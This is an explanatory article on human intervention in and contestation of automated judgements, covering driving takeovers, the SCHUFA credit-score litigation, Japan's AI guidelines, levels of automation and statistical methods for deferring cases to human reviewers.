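# Human intervention and the right to contest AI judgements

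## What handing over and contesting mean

Automated systems score loan applicants, flag benefit claims as possible fraud, mark suspicious areas on mammograms and drive cars along motorways. An automated judgement is any score, classification, recommendation or decision that such a system produces, whether or not a human later acts on it. Sometimes a human has to step in. A handover is the transfer of the decision, or the physical controls, from the system to a human or back again. To contest a judgement is to challenge it, usually as the person it affects, and require someone to reconsider it and, if it is wrong, change it.

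### A car and a loan

Suppose a driver on a motorway has switched on an Automated Lane Keeping System, which steers, accelerates and brakes while it runs. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes the system in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* as performing the driving task instead of the driver. She may be reading something on the dashboard display. Then the car approaches roadworks that the system cannot handle, and the system issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control within a set time. The United Nations vehicle rules call this a transition demand. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the rules, explains that any display the driver was using for something else shuts off as soon as the demand is issued. She is driving again and must quickly work out what the traffic is doing.

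In the second case, which is real, a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros in July 2018. SCHUFA, a credit agency with data on nearly every adult in the country, sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which put her in a band labelled "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although SCHUFA's records showed no payment problems, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Such a score is a probability. The agency groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did.

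The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records how SCHUFA responded when the applicant asked how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

The driver is an operator, meaning a human who supervises a system or takes over from it. The loan applicant is an affected person: the judgement touches her rights or interests, but she neither used the system nor had any control over it. Any operator in her case worked at the bank. The roles can overlap, since a driver who botches the takeover may get hurt. Other people near the car may also be hurt, but they have no part in operating it. The Conference toward AI Network Society, a body convened by Japan's communications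 ministry, drew similar distinctions in its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018). In that draft, a bank with a loan-screening system is an "end user", the applicant is an "indirect user", and a pedestrian whom a self-driving taxi might hit is a "third party".

An operator needs time, a view of the situation and working controls. An affected person first has to find out that a system judged her, and then needs someone who will listen.

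### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a human's position in terms of a loop, and the most useful way to define each position is by what happens if the human does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on this in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. The human is in the loop, and works as a gate, if no output can take effect without their contribution. The human is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the output goes ahead by default but they can stop or change it. The human is out of the loop, or simply absent, if the output takes effect and nobody could have stopped it in time.

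Two designs that look nearly identical can fall on different sides of this line. One system carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. Another gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. These are neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation from 2000, but if the human is away, only the second system acts.

One person can hold several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car changes lanes only when the driver confirms (in the loop), picks its own route unless she overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in emergencies faster than she could react. She might still have set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, and Baum and Laux count that as a form of on-the-loop control, along with periodic audits of a system's logs. Both influence how the system behaves later, but neither can correct a decision as it is being made.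 If a bank refuses an applicant on Tuesday, an audit on Friday doesn't help her unless somebody reopens her file.

Other writers define the terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) ties them to risk, with humans in the loop for high-risk and medium-risk systems and on the loop for low-risk ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It identifies drawbacks to each arrangement. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volumes rise. Humans who supervise the system become less vigilant over time, and those who review only overall performance notice harm to individuals late.

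Some of the confusion comes from the history of the phrase "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. With such varied meanings, the phrase fits almost any product. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that people now use it to imply a safety that the dominant deployed systems do not have, much as "greenwashing" implies environmental virtue. The complaint is fair when the phrase is used without a definition. When a causal test defines it, the phrase does convey information, but only about the human's position in the process. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking is in the loop, and Baum and Laux are clear that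 such a person oversees nothing.

In the loan case, whether a human is in the loop also depends on which process one looks at. An employee who must sign the bank's lending decision is in the loop for that decision, but no human takes part in SCHUFA's calculation of the score. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. On that basis, the CJEU held that producing the score was already an automated decision under EU data protection law. The judges were concerned that otherwise the agency could say that it only calculated the score, while the bank could not explain the score because it lacked the information behind it.

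### Who starts the intervention

The system itself issues the takeover request on the motorway. The equivalent in office work is deferral, where a system leaves a single case to a human instead of deciding it. Both depend on the system detecting a problem, so a system that is wrong but detects nothing amiss will not ask a human to step in.

An operator can also step in unprompted. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who takes control until she is past a construction site and then gives it back. When a system decides cases, the equivalent is to reject or amend one decision while the system continues with the rest. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for such temporary changes, which excludes emergency stops, because they end the whole process, and reconfiguration, because it changes the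 system permanently.

Some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances because merging cars trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant and restores it after a preset time. This solves the problem of forgetting, but operator-started intervention still depends on the operator noticing that something is wrong in a system designed to spare her from watching.

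The remaining source is the affected person. The loan applicant knew things that no one else had reason to look up, such as how she had handled her mortgage. For certain automated decisions, EU law gives people in her position the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. But she can act only once the judgement exists and she has heard of it, and by then the bank has usually said no. Contesting therefore suits decisions that can wait or that somebody can still undo. A pedestrian in front of a moving car can hardly use it, and afterwards there is only an inquiry and perhaps compensation.

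Contesting also works one case at a time. Herrmann gives the example of a fraud-detection system that wrongly flags almost everyone with dual citizenship. Successful complaints would clear the people who made them, but the system would still flag other dual citizens. Herrmann argues that such a pattern calls for reconfiguring the system.

### Four things an affected person may want

A person who objects to an automated judgement may want an explanation, a human to look at her case, or a different outcome, which here means the loan. She may also want the machine's judgement to carry less weight relative to everything else known about her. People tend to treat these aims as the same, but the German case shows how different they can be.

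The applicant complained to the data protection regulator of the state of Hesse in October 2018 and lost in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which sent questions to the CJEU and ruled in her favour in late 2025. (PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November; IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), a chamber of commerce bulletin, dates it to 19 December.) SCHUFA had to say which of her data it had used, rank them by influence on the result and describe how changes in them would have altered the score. General information about scoring was not enough, but SCHUFA did not have to publish its algorithm.

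After seven years she had won an explanation. The order required the regulator to act against SCHUFA but let the regulator choose how. TeamBank was not a party, and nobody had to reconsider the loan. SCHUFA had told the CJEU that it had already erased the disputed score, but erasing it did not oblige any bank to lend to her.

An explanation can lead to a better outcome when it exposes a factual mistake, such as a wrong address. It helps much less when the data are right and the person disputes the score based on them. In *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* ("No correction of score values", 2025), the Bavarian regional court LG Landshut rejected a demand to correct a credit score on the ground that a score is a value judgement and so cannot be "incorrect". Other courts may disagree, but under this reasoning a person can learn why she scored badly and still be unable to have the score corrected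 if the data are accurate.

SCHUFA's newer score is another example. It ranges from 100 to 999 points and is based on twelve criteria, and SCHUFA says consumers and companies now see the same number. For *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) gathered complaints about the score from March to May 2026. One man knew that he lost points for switching providers to save money, but he continued to lose them. Another had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, but scored 695. vzbv warns that these striking cases, which come from advice centres, don't show how common such problems are.

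Having a person review a decision guarantees little by itself. Another person in the vzbv report disagreed with his score and asked SCHUFA to check it. He said SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and could not be changed. Even if an employee did study his file, he received no new outcome and no reasons.

The outcome can also change without a human looking at the case or the score counting for any less. For example, the agency might correct an outdated entry, which raises the applicant's score, so the same automatic rule that refused her a loan now approves it.

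Weight is the hardest of the four to check from outside. TeamBank argued that the score was one of many considerations, along with income and existing debts, but the Wiesbaden court found that the bank relied on it heavily enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the regional court in Bamberg had reasoned similarly in March 2025, saying that a score can play the determining role without being the only reason for a decision.

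An applicant can therefore learn very little from the length of the list of factors. It would be more useful to count how many people with a poor score but otherwise good applications get the loan. If hardly any do, the score has nearly all the weight. The CJEU's reasoning rests on a similar finding about the banks' behaviour, and a commentary on the judgment in Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this behaviour made the score a decision. Reducing the score's weight would not necessarily get an applicant the loan, because someone with a poor score and a low income might be refused on income alone.

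### Where the two questions meet

Human review is a handover. A reviewer takes over a case from a system partway through, without having followed it, much like the driver looking up from her display. To do anything useful, she needs the relevant data, some account of how the system reached its result, enough time, and the authority to overrule it.

In the loan case, two organisations each had only some of these things. Someone at the bank could have granted the loan but could not see what the score was based on. Someone at SCHUFA could have seen that but, by the company's own account, had no say over the loan. Under a right to review by either of them, the reviewer would have lacked either the necessary information or the necessary authority. The value of a right to human review depends on how well the case is handed over, and even a well-designed handover does not help an applicant who cannot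 trigger it.

In 2018, the Japanese government's Conference toward AI Network Society drafted non-binding principles that put two questions under the single heading of "human intervention": when people should decide whether to use an AI's judgement, and what needs attention when a machine under AI control shifts to human operation. Its *Detailed Explanation on Key Points Concerning AI Utilization Principles* (2019) kept the questions together and lengthened the draft's short list of example criteria for when a human is necessary. For machines, it recommended that the parties settle in advance who is responsible before, during and after the shift to manual control. For decisions about people, it warned that a human with the final say might never depart from the AI's answer, and recommended fixing beforehand which points that human has to judge.

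## Deciding in advance which judgements need a human

A bank that installs a loan-screening system has to decide, before the first application comes in, which answers the system may send out without human review. In its 2019 guidelines, the Conference toward AI Network Society says that companies that provide AI services, and businesses that use them, should let a human decide whether to act on an AI's judgement "if necessary and possible". It offers five criteria for necessity as examples, and three more under the principle of fairness.

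### Five general criteria

The list opens with the rights, benefits and intentions that the judgement affects. Someone whose benefit is wrongly stopped can lose their home, which is far more serious than wasting an evening on a badly recommended film. The Conference doesn't rank rights, but it describes what can go wrong in profiling, which means using data to assess or predict things about a person. For instance, a system may judge someone on only a few characteristics, or count an unfavourable decision about a group they resemble against them. The Conference gives no example of an affected intention, but one might be a patient's wish not to have an operation that a system recommends, however sound the recommendation is.

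The next criterion is how reliable the AI's judgement is compared with a human's. If the AI gets 5% of cases wrong, that favours human involvement when people get 2% of the same cases wrong, but counts against it when they get 20% wrong. To use this criterion, a company has to measure the error rates of its staff as well as its software. It also has to decide whether to compare the AI with the average employee, the best one, or one who has already seen the AI's answer.

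The time available for a human decision also matters, and it must be long enough for the person to understand the case as well as act on it. The person's ability to decide matters too. The Conference treats this ability as something people can acquire, and recommends that consumers who give final approval to an AI's decision learn the necessary skills. A lack of staff training therefore only partly justifies a company's choice to leave people out.

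The remaining general criterion is the need to protect the "target for decision", in the tentative English translation. The example contrasts an individual application by a human with a mass application by an AI. Presumably, someone who applies for herself has a stronger claim to a human's attention than software that files thousands of requests. The example fits less well now that a person who needs a loan can have an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, apply on her behalf, because an application sent by a machine may still be for a human.

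### Three criteria for fairness

The Conference toward AI Network Society adds three situations in which fairness may require a human. One is when statistics can't support a prediction well. The Conference gives the example of staff management, where employees' skills and productivity change over time and a system can't use information that nobody recorded. A manager may know that an employee's poor year coincided with a parent's illness, but the database only has the sales figures.

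A human may also be necessary when a decision needs a justifiable reason. For example, an employer should be able to explain a staff appraisal to the employee. Accuracy alone doesn't meet this need, because an appraisal system could predict performance very well and still give the employee no reason that she could accept or dispute.

The third situation is when an AI judgement is likely to discriminate by race, belief or gender because the training data are biased against minorities. Removing the sensitive information doesn't necessarily help. The Conference describes credit screening that ignores gender but uses income. If far more men than women have high incomes, the results will still differ by gender.

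For fairness, the human's task is also slightly wider. She may decide how to use the AI's judgement as well as whether to adopt it, so she can give a score less weight without discarding it.

### From the 2018 draft to version 1.2

In July 2018, the criteria for human intervention were still unsettled. The Conference toward AI Network Society asked what they could be, using medical care as its example, and suggested four: the rights and intentions affected, relative reliability, time, and ability. The need to protect the target of the decision was added only in 2019.

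One change in wording, however, could narrow the first criterion. The draft referred to the rights of "indirect users", such as loan applicants, but the English version of the 2019 text refers to "end users", which in the draft meant the bank. A literal reader could conclude that the criterion no longer covers the applicant, though the Conference can hardly have meant to protect the bank instead.

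In April 2024 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry merged the 2019 guidelines with two other documents to form the *AI Guidelines for Business*. The current version, 1.2 (2026), is still not binding. Its main text sets out what businesses should do, and an appendix suggests how.

The appendix to version 1.1, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2025), lists all eight criteria together, once for companies that provide AI and once for businesses that use it. The first criterion now covers "non-business users", a term that extends to people who never use the system but may be harmed by it, so it includes the loan applicant again. The list has also moved under fairness, which is an odd place for time and reliability because they matter just as much when a machine might injure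 someone.

The fairness principle in version 1.2's main text includes the duty but not the list. It says businesses should consider timely human intervention instead of letting AI decide alone, and should guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It suggests training and having the human work out her own grounds before she approves anything. The ministries also ask, under the safety principle, that humans be able to control AI as necessary, depending on how severe and likely a violation of rights would be.

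Version 1.2 also defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. It defines "physical AI" as a system that senses its surroundings, works out how to reach a goal that humans have set, and acts on it without human intervention. Because the definition of physical AI excludes human intervention when the system acts, any human involvement has to come before or after the action.

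The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), the appendix to version 1.2, warns that agents may order goods or delete files when nobody wanted them to. It adds in a footnote that human monitoring alone may well fail to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems, and suggests looking into systems that monitor each other. The Conference had already mentioned double-checking with another AI in 2019, but as an aid to the human who confirms a judgement. In the 2026 footnote, the second system makes up for the limits of human monitoring. It might catch errors faster than any person could, but it may also make the same mistakes as the first system if both learned from similar data.

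### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had approached the problem decades earlier by asking how much of a job a machine should take over. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the scale its best-known form in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000).

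| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
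| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Baum and Laux's test classifies the human's role by what happens if she does nothing. She is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 she is usually out of the loop, because she finds out after the system has acted.

A single number describes many systems badly because a system can automate much of one part of a task and leave another part entirely to a person. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the example of a cancer-detection system that combines a patient's medical history and genetic data with live endoscope images and highlights suspicious areas. The physician then looks at the highlighted image and makes the diagnosis.

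Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer sets a level of automation for each stage. The cancer system is high on analysis and low on choice, while an emergency brake is high on all four.

They proposed choosing the levels by first looking at how automation affects the operator. It may reduce her workload, but it may also leave her less aware of the situation, too trusting of the machine and out of practice. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be, and revises the levels. They were generally wary of high automation for risky decisions, but made an exception where a human could not respond in time. For instance, when a nuclear reactor has a serious fault, the control rods drop without anyone's approval.

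Much of this overlaps with the Japanese criteria. The engineers add that an operator who only supervises may lose the skill that justified having her there. But their scheme doesn't include a right to an explanation for the people affected. That is understandable in work on aircraft and control rooms, where the automation mostly handled machinery and did not judge people.

The loan case also shows a weakness in the four stages. Formally, SCHUFA only did the analysis and the bank made the decision, but in practice a poor score determined that decision, whatever level of automation the bank thought it had set for that stage.

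Once the levels are set, a designer still has to choose the kind of intervention. Baum, Laux and Herrmann distinguish interventions by whether they can change a pending decision or only later ones, and by whether their effect is temporary or permanent. "This needs a human" is an incomplete specification because a bank could satisfy it with either an employee who can amend one refusal or an analyst who adjusts the scoring model every spring.

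### Braking, lending and reading scans

The table applies the five general criteria to an emergency brake, a refused loan and a medical scan.

| Criterion | Emergency braking | Loan refusal | Reading a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and intentions affected | Life and limb, including other people's | Access to credit, perhaps a home | Health, sometimes life, and wishes about treatment |
| Reliability compared with a human | Reacts faster, but sometimes brakes for nothing | Hard to check for people who were refused | Varies with the task and the patients |
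| Time for a human decision | Less than a second or two | Days | Usually hours or days, minutes in an emergency |
| Operator's ability | Any licensed driver, perhaps distracted | An employee who may not know what the score rests on | A trained specialist |
| Need to protect the person judged | High, but a pedestrian can't apply to anyone | High for an individual applicant | High |

Emergency braking has to happen too quickly for a driver to approve it first. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver who takes one second to react has travelled that far before she touches the pedal. Engineers still decide beforehand what level of confidence the system needs to brake, and investigators examine the logs afterwards if it brakes unnecessarily.

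A loan refusal, by contrast, is well suited to human review. The bank has days to decide, the applicant has a lot to lose, and all three fairness criteria apply, since the score predicts behaviour years ahead, the applicant can reasonably expect a reason, and income data can carry a gender gap into the result. The bank also has poor evidence about how reliable its refusals are, and these are the judgements that applicants dispute. It can see which borrowers failed to repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. There is a good case for sending refusals to an employee and letting the system approve the rest, provided that the employee can see more than the score.

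Scans are the easiest of the three to give to a human, because a specialist is already there and usually has time. It is harder to decide when she should come in. She could read every image and then look at the machine's result, or read only the images that the system marks as suspicious. The second arrangement saves a lot of work, but no human sees a tumour that the system missed. A hospital could defend either arrangement under the Japanese criteria.

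### Where the criteria conflict

In the braking case, the stakes are high enough to call for a human, but there is no time for one to act. The Conference lists both stakes and time among the criteria for necessity, although its phrase "if necessary and possible" suggests a way to separate them. The rights affected, the need for protection and the need for a reason bear on whether a human is necessary, while time and ability bear on whether a human could do anything useful. If a human is necessary but can't act in time, the company has to change something. It can involve a human earlier, slow the process down, or not give the task to a machine at all. A car about to hit someone can't wait for a human decision, but an agent about to delete a folder usually can.

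Adding human review because the stakes are high can also make the results less reliable. Suppose a system misreads 20 of 1,000 scans, and a reviewer corrects 12 of those errors but wrongly changes 15 correct readings. The hospital now has 23 errors and is also paying for the review. If the real figures look like this, the importance of the scans is as good a reason to remove the reviewer as it was to add her.

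Bias raises a similar difficulty, because the human may have the same prejudice as the data. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes an IT company whose recruitment system discriminated against women, reportedly because ten years of past CVs had come mostly from men. The company tried to correct the system, then abandoned it for fear of introducing another form of discrimination. If a firm's recruiters favoured men during those ten years, giving them the final say would not remove the problem.

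The guidelines don't weight or rank the eight criteria, set a minimum for any of them, or specify whether one alone can be enough. Two banks could consider all eight for identical loans, and one could hire reviewers while the other hired none, yet both could claim to have followed the guidelines. The list also omits the cost of human review, though it surely influences what companies do.

There are reasons for the looseness. The ministries prefer goals to detailed rules, which they think might inhibit innovation, and want precautions to match the level of risk. A formula that suited both brakes and loans would be hard to write. Length is a concern as well: the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides on the latest update, mentions the growing volume of the guidelines and the needs of local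 governments and small businesses that are only starting. Still, the ministries could ask a company to record which criterion decided the matter and why, without setting any weights. An applicant would then have something specific to challenge. (Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further and makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.)

### Better systems and older lists

A fixed list of tasks that need a human goes out of date as systems improve. If a hospital required a specialist to read every scan in 2019 because software missed too many tumours, the rule loses its basis once the software misses fewer than the specialist does. Keeping the rule then exposes patients to delays and errors that the software would have avoided. The case for requiring a human may also be weakening in staff appraisal, which the Conference gave in 2019 as an example of a judgement that needs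 people. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Outline of AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2* (2026) lists an AI recruitment assistant for interviews and evaluations among the benefits of newer AI.

The usual reply is that reliability is only one of the criteria. A more accurate credit score doesn't make a loan less important to the applicant or give her the reason she is owed. This reply is sound, but it is strongest for decisions that someone must justify to the person concerned. It is much weaker for medical scans, where most patients presumably care more about a correct reading than about who produced it. Even the need for a reason could become a weaker argument for involving a human if AI systems gave explanations that people could test and dispute.

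The Conference toward AI Network Society expected that an AI's accuracy might decline after its introduction, and asked companies to set a reference level beforehand and retrain the system if its accuracy fell below that level. A lending model built in a boom may judge people badly in a recession, so a company that has removed its human reviewers may need them back.

Both problems come from treating the answers as permanent. The criteria can last much longer than any list of tasks. The worksheet the ministries supply with version 1.2 has a space for a review date. A bank could use it to recheck its refusals each year, with new error rates for the system and its staff.

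## How a system decides to pass a case to a person

A bank that sends some loan applications to an employee and lets its system decide the rest needs a rule for sorting them as they arrive. For each application, the standard rule compares the average loss if the system decides with the cost of having a person decide.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs 100 and a review costs 5, in any currency, and assume for now that the employee who does the review is always right. If the system has a 2% chance of being wrong about an application, letting it decide costs 2 on average, which is less than the review. At 20%, the average cost rises to 20, and a review is worth paying for whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

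If a system has a probability *p* of being wrong, an error costs *L* and a review costs *c*, then letting the system decide costs *pL* on average. The system should hand over the case when *pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c/L*. Engineers call this Chow's rule after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and cases the system declines to decide.

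For a yes-or-no question, the rule produces three zones. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a handover is a fifth as bad as an error. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and hands over everything in between. It only needs to put each case in the correct zone, so it doesn't matter whether the probability is 88% or 96%. If a handover is more than half as bad as an error, the system should never hand over a yes-or-no question, because a coin toss is right half the time.

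### Reviewers make mistakes too

If the bank's employees get 4% of cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is 5 plus 4% of 100, or 9. The system should now defer only when its own chance of error is above 9%. If *q* is the reviewer's chance of error, the rule becomes *p* > *q* + *c/L*. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) uses the same sum, expected error plus a consultation fee, to choose among several experts.

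| Reviewers' error rate | Average cost of the human route | Defer when the system's chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5% |
| 4% | 9 | 9% |
| 10% | 15 | 15% |

If the system has a 12% chance of error on an application, it should pass the application to a person when the staff err in 4% of cases, but keep it when they err in 10%. A bank with worse reviewers should therefore use them less, because a review is less useful when it is more likely to be wrong, though this may seem backwards to anyone who thinks of human review as a safeguard.

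The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. Suppose that when the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, it loses 40 in profit and she suffers harm worth 60. A bank that ignores her harm would set the threshold at 4% plus 5/40, or 16.5%. Applicants with a 9% to 16.5% chance of a wrong refusal would then get no review, although reviewing them would be worth the cost if the bank also counted their losses.

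The rule for passing a case to a person is based only on the risk of error. If the system is 97% sure that it should refuse an applicant, the 3% chance of error is too low to send her file to an employee, even if she is owed a reason. A bank that wants a person to check every refusal has to add that as a separate requirement.

### Learning to defer

The 4% error rate is an average, and reviewers are better at some cases than others. A loan officer may be good at judging self-employed applicants, because she can read their accounts, and bad at judging people who have just arrived from abroad. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of error on one application of each kind. If the officer errs on 4% of the self-employed and 30% of the newcomers, human review costs 9 for the first application and 35 for the second, so the system should hand over the first and keep the second. A confidence threshold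 can't separate the two, because the system's confidence is the same for both.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes "learning to defer", in which a model considers how well the human would do when deciding whether to pass on a case. It gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. An older method, rejection learning, gives the model the same penalty during training for every case it passes on. Learning to defer replaces that fixed penalty with the human's error on each case. The paper proves that the two methods are equivalent if the human performs equally well on every case.

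They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second model standing in for the human. In one test they made this simulated human unreliable about younger defendants by flipping its answers about them 30% of the time. The system learned to defer less often on younger defendants and more often on older ones. Although the simulated human was less accurate overall than the model, the best combinations of the two beat either alone. Rejection learning was less accurate at every rate of deferral.

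Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when human review carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer if the human is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. To train a system to follow this rule, they treated "defer" as one more possible answer, so a model that sorted pictures into ten categories had eleven outputs. Each training case included the true answer and the human's answer. Training rewarded the model for choosing the true answer, and also for choosing "defer" if the human had been right.

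Training the two parts together also lets the model sacrifice accuracy on cases that the human handles well. Mozannar and Sontag made artificial data with two groups, one of which the human judged expertly, and used a simple model that could only separate yes from no with a straight line. When trained on everyone, the model tended to draw a line that suited neither group, but when trained to defer, it could fit the line mainly to the group that the human found hard. Over 200 random versions of the problem, joint training beat comparing separately trained confidence scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

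Higher accuracy isn't always worth the cost. In an experiment with photographs and a simulated reviewer based on real people's labels, learning to defer got 96.3% right, compared with 95.1% for separate confidence scores. But it passed about 48% of the images to the reviewer, while the confidence scores passed 21%. At the loan example's prices, the extra reviews would cost 139 for every 100 images and prevent errors worth only 120. The experiment didn't include the cost of the reviewer's time. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a designer can easily add it, and a bank certainly should.

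The method also needs past cases that record both the human's judgement and the correct answer, which many organisations lack. A hospital can often get the correct answer from a biopsy, but a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The data also describe particular reviewers, so they may no longer apply when those people change jobs. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many reviewers, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes.

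### An overconfident model

So far the system's estimates of its own chance of error have been accurate. Suppose instead that it reports a 6% chance of error for each of 1,000 applications, but 12% of its decisions are wrong. It decides all of them itself, since 6% is below the 9% threshold. The bank loses an average of 12 per application when a review would have cost 9, so the overconfidence costs it 3,000 in total. If the system always reports half its true error rate, the bank can correct for this by lowering the threshold on the reported figure to 4.5%.

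Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. To check it, the bank groups past cases by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group. It can then adjust the stated confidence to match the observed accuracy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues write in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) that developers rarely check calibration even for the population as a whole, and that neural networks can be accurate but badly calibrated.

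A system's reported chance of error can also be accurate for the whole population but wrong for part of it. Suppose the system reports a 6% chance of error for each of 1,000 applicants. It errs 4% of the time in a large group of 900 and 24% of the time in a small group of 100. That makes 36 errors in the large group and 24 in the small one, or 6% overall, so the system passes the check. But it sends nobody to a human, even though reviewing everyone in the small group would reduce the expected cost from 24 to 9.

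### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids relying on the model's probabilities at face value. The bank takes, say, 1,000 past loans that it did not use for training and whose outcomes it knows. For each one, it looks up the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It then finds a cut-off that 90% of these figures reach, perhaps 0.3. (The exact procedure includes a small adjustment for the limited number of past loans.)

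For each new application, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 80% to "will repay" and 20% to "will default", only the first answer remains and the system decides. If it gives 60% and 40%, both remain and a person decides. An overconfident model gives some true outcomes very low probabilities, which lowers the cut-off and sends more cases to people.

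The remaining answers will include the true one about 90% of the time, however poor the model is, as long as new applicants resemble the past borrowers. This rate applies to all applications together, so the error rate among the cases that the system decides by itself can be higher than 10%. Suppose both answers remain for 600 of 1,000 applications. Those 600 can't be misses, because one of the two answers must be true. All of the roughly 100 permitted misses could then fall among the 400 automatic decisions, an error rate of 25%. A bank that wants at most 10% errors among automatic decisions has to measure the errors on those decisions directly.

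The guarantee is also an average over everyone, so it may not hold for a small group. The bank can find a separate cut-off for each group if it knows which group each person belongs to and has enough past cases. The method does not help when a recession makes new borrowers unlike the old ones, or when the bank considers people it never used to lend to.

### When too many cases qualify

On a busy day, 120 applications are above the 9% threshold, but the staff can review only 80. Suppose that of the 120, 40 have a 30% chance of error, 40 have a 20% chance and 40 have a 12% chance. If reviewers err in 4% of cases, each review saves 21 in the first group, 11 in the second and 3 in the third. The staff should review the 80 applications with the largest savings, for a total of 1,280. If applications arrive in random order, reviewing the first 80 would save about 933.

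For that day the threshold is effectively between 12% and 20%. The system decides the other 40 applications at an extra expected cost of 120, or 3 each. Overtime would be worthwhile if it added less than 3 to the cost of a review, and waiting until a quieter day would be worthwhile if the delay cost less than 3 per applicant. The best policy for the bank is rather arbitrary for the applicants, though, because someone with a 12% chance of a wrong decision would get a human review on Tuesday but not on Monday.

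Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, extended this to a continuous queue for a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Their threshold depends on the backlog, because each case that joins the queue adds to the congestion for later ones. To measure confidence, they have the LLM answer the same question several times and count how many answers agree. A model can repeat the same mistake, so the system has to learn how often answers at each level of agreement are correct.

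The system can learn how accurate the model is only from the cases it defers, because nobody checks the others. If the model happens to do well on a few early cases at some level of agreement, the system may stop deferring such cases and never get the evidence that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by starting with a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which moves closer to the observed rate as reviews accumulate. They tested the method on maths problems and medical questions. In a run of 50,000 medical questions, accounting for the queue was essential when experts fell behind, but made no difference when they finished each case before the next one came.

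The model's main weakness is its assumption that experts are always right. If reviewers err in 4% of cases, the system learns partly from wrong answers, and in lending a correct answer may not be available for years.

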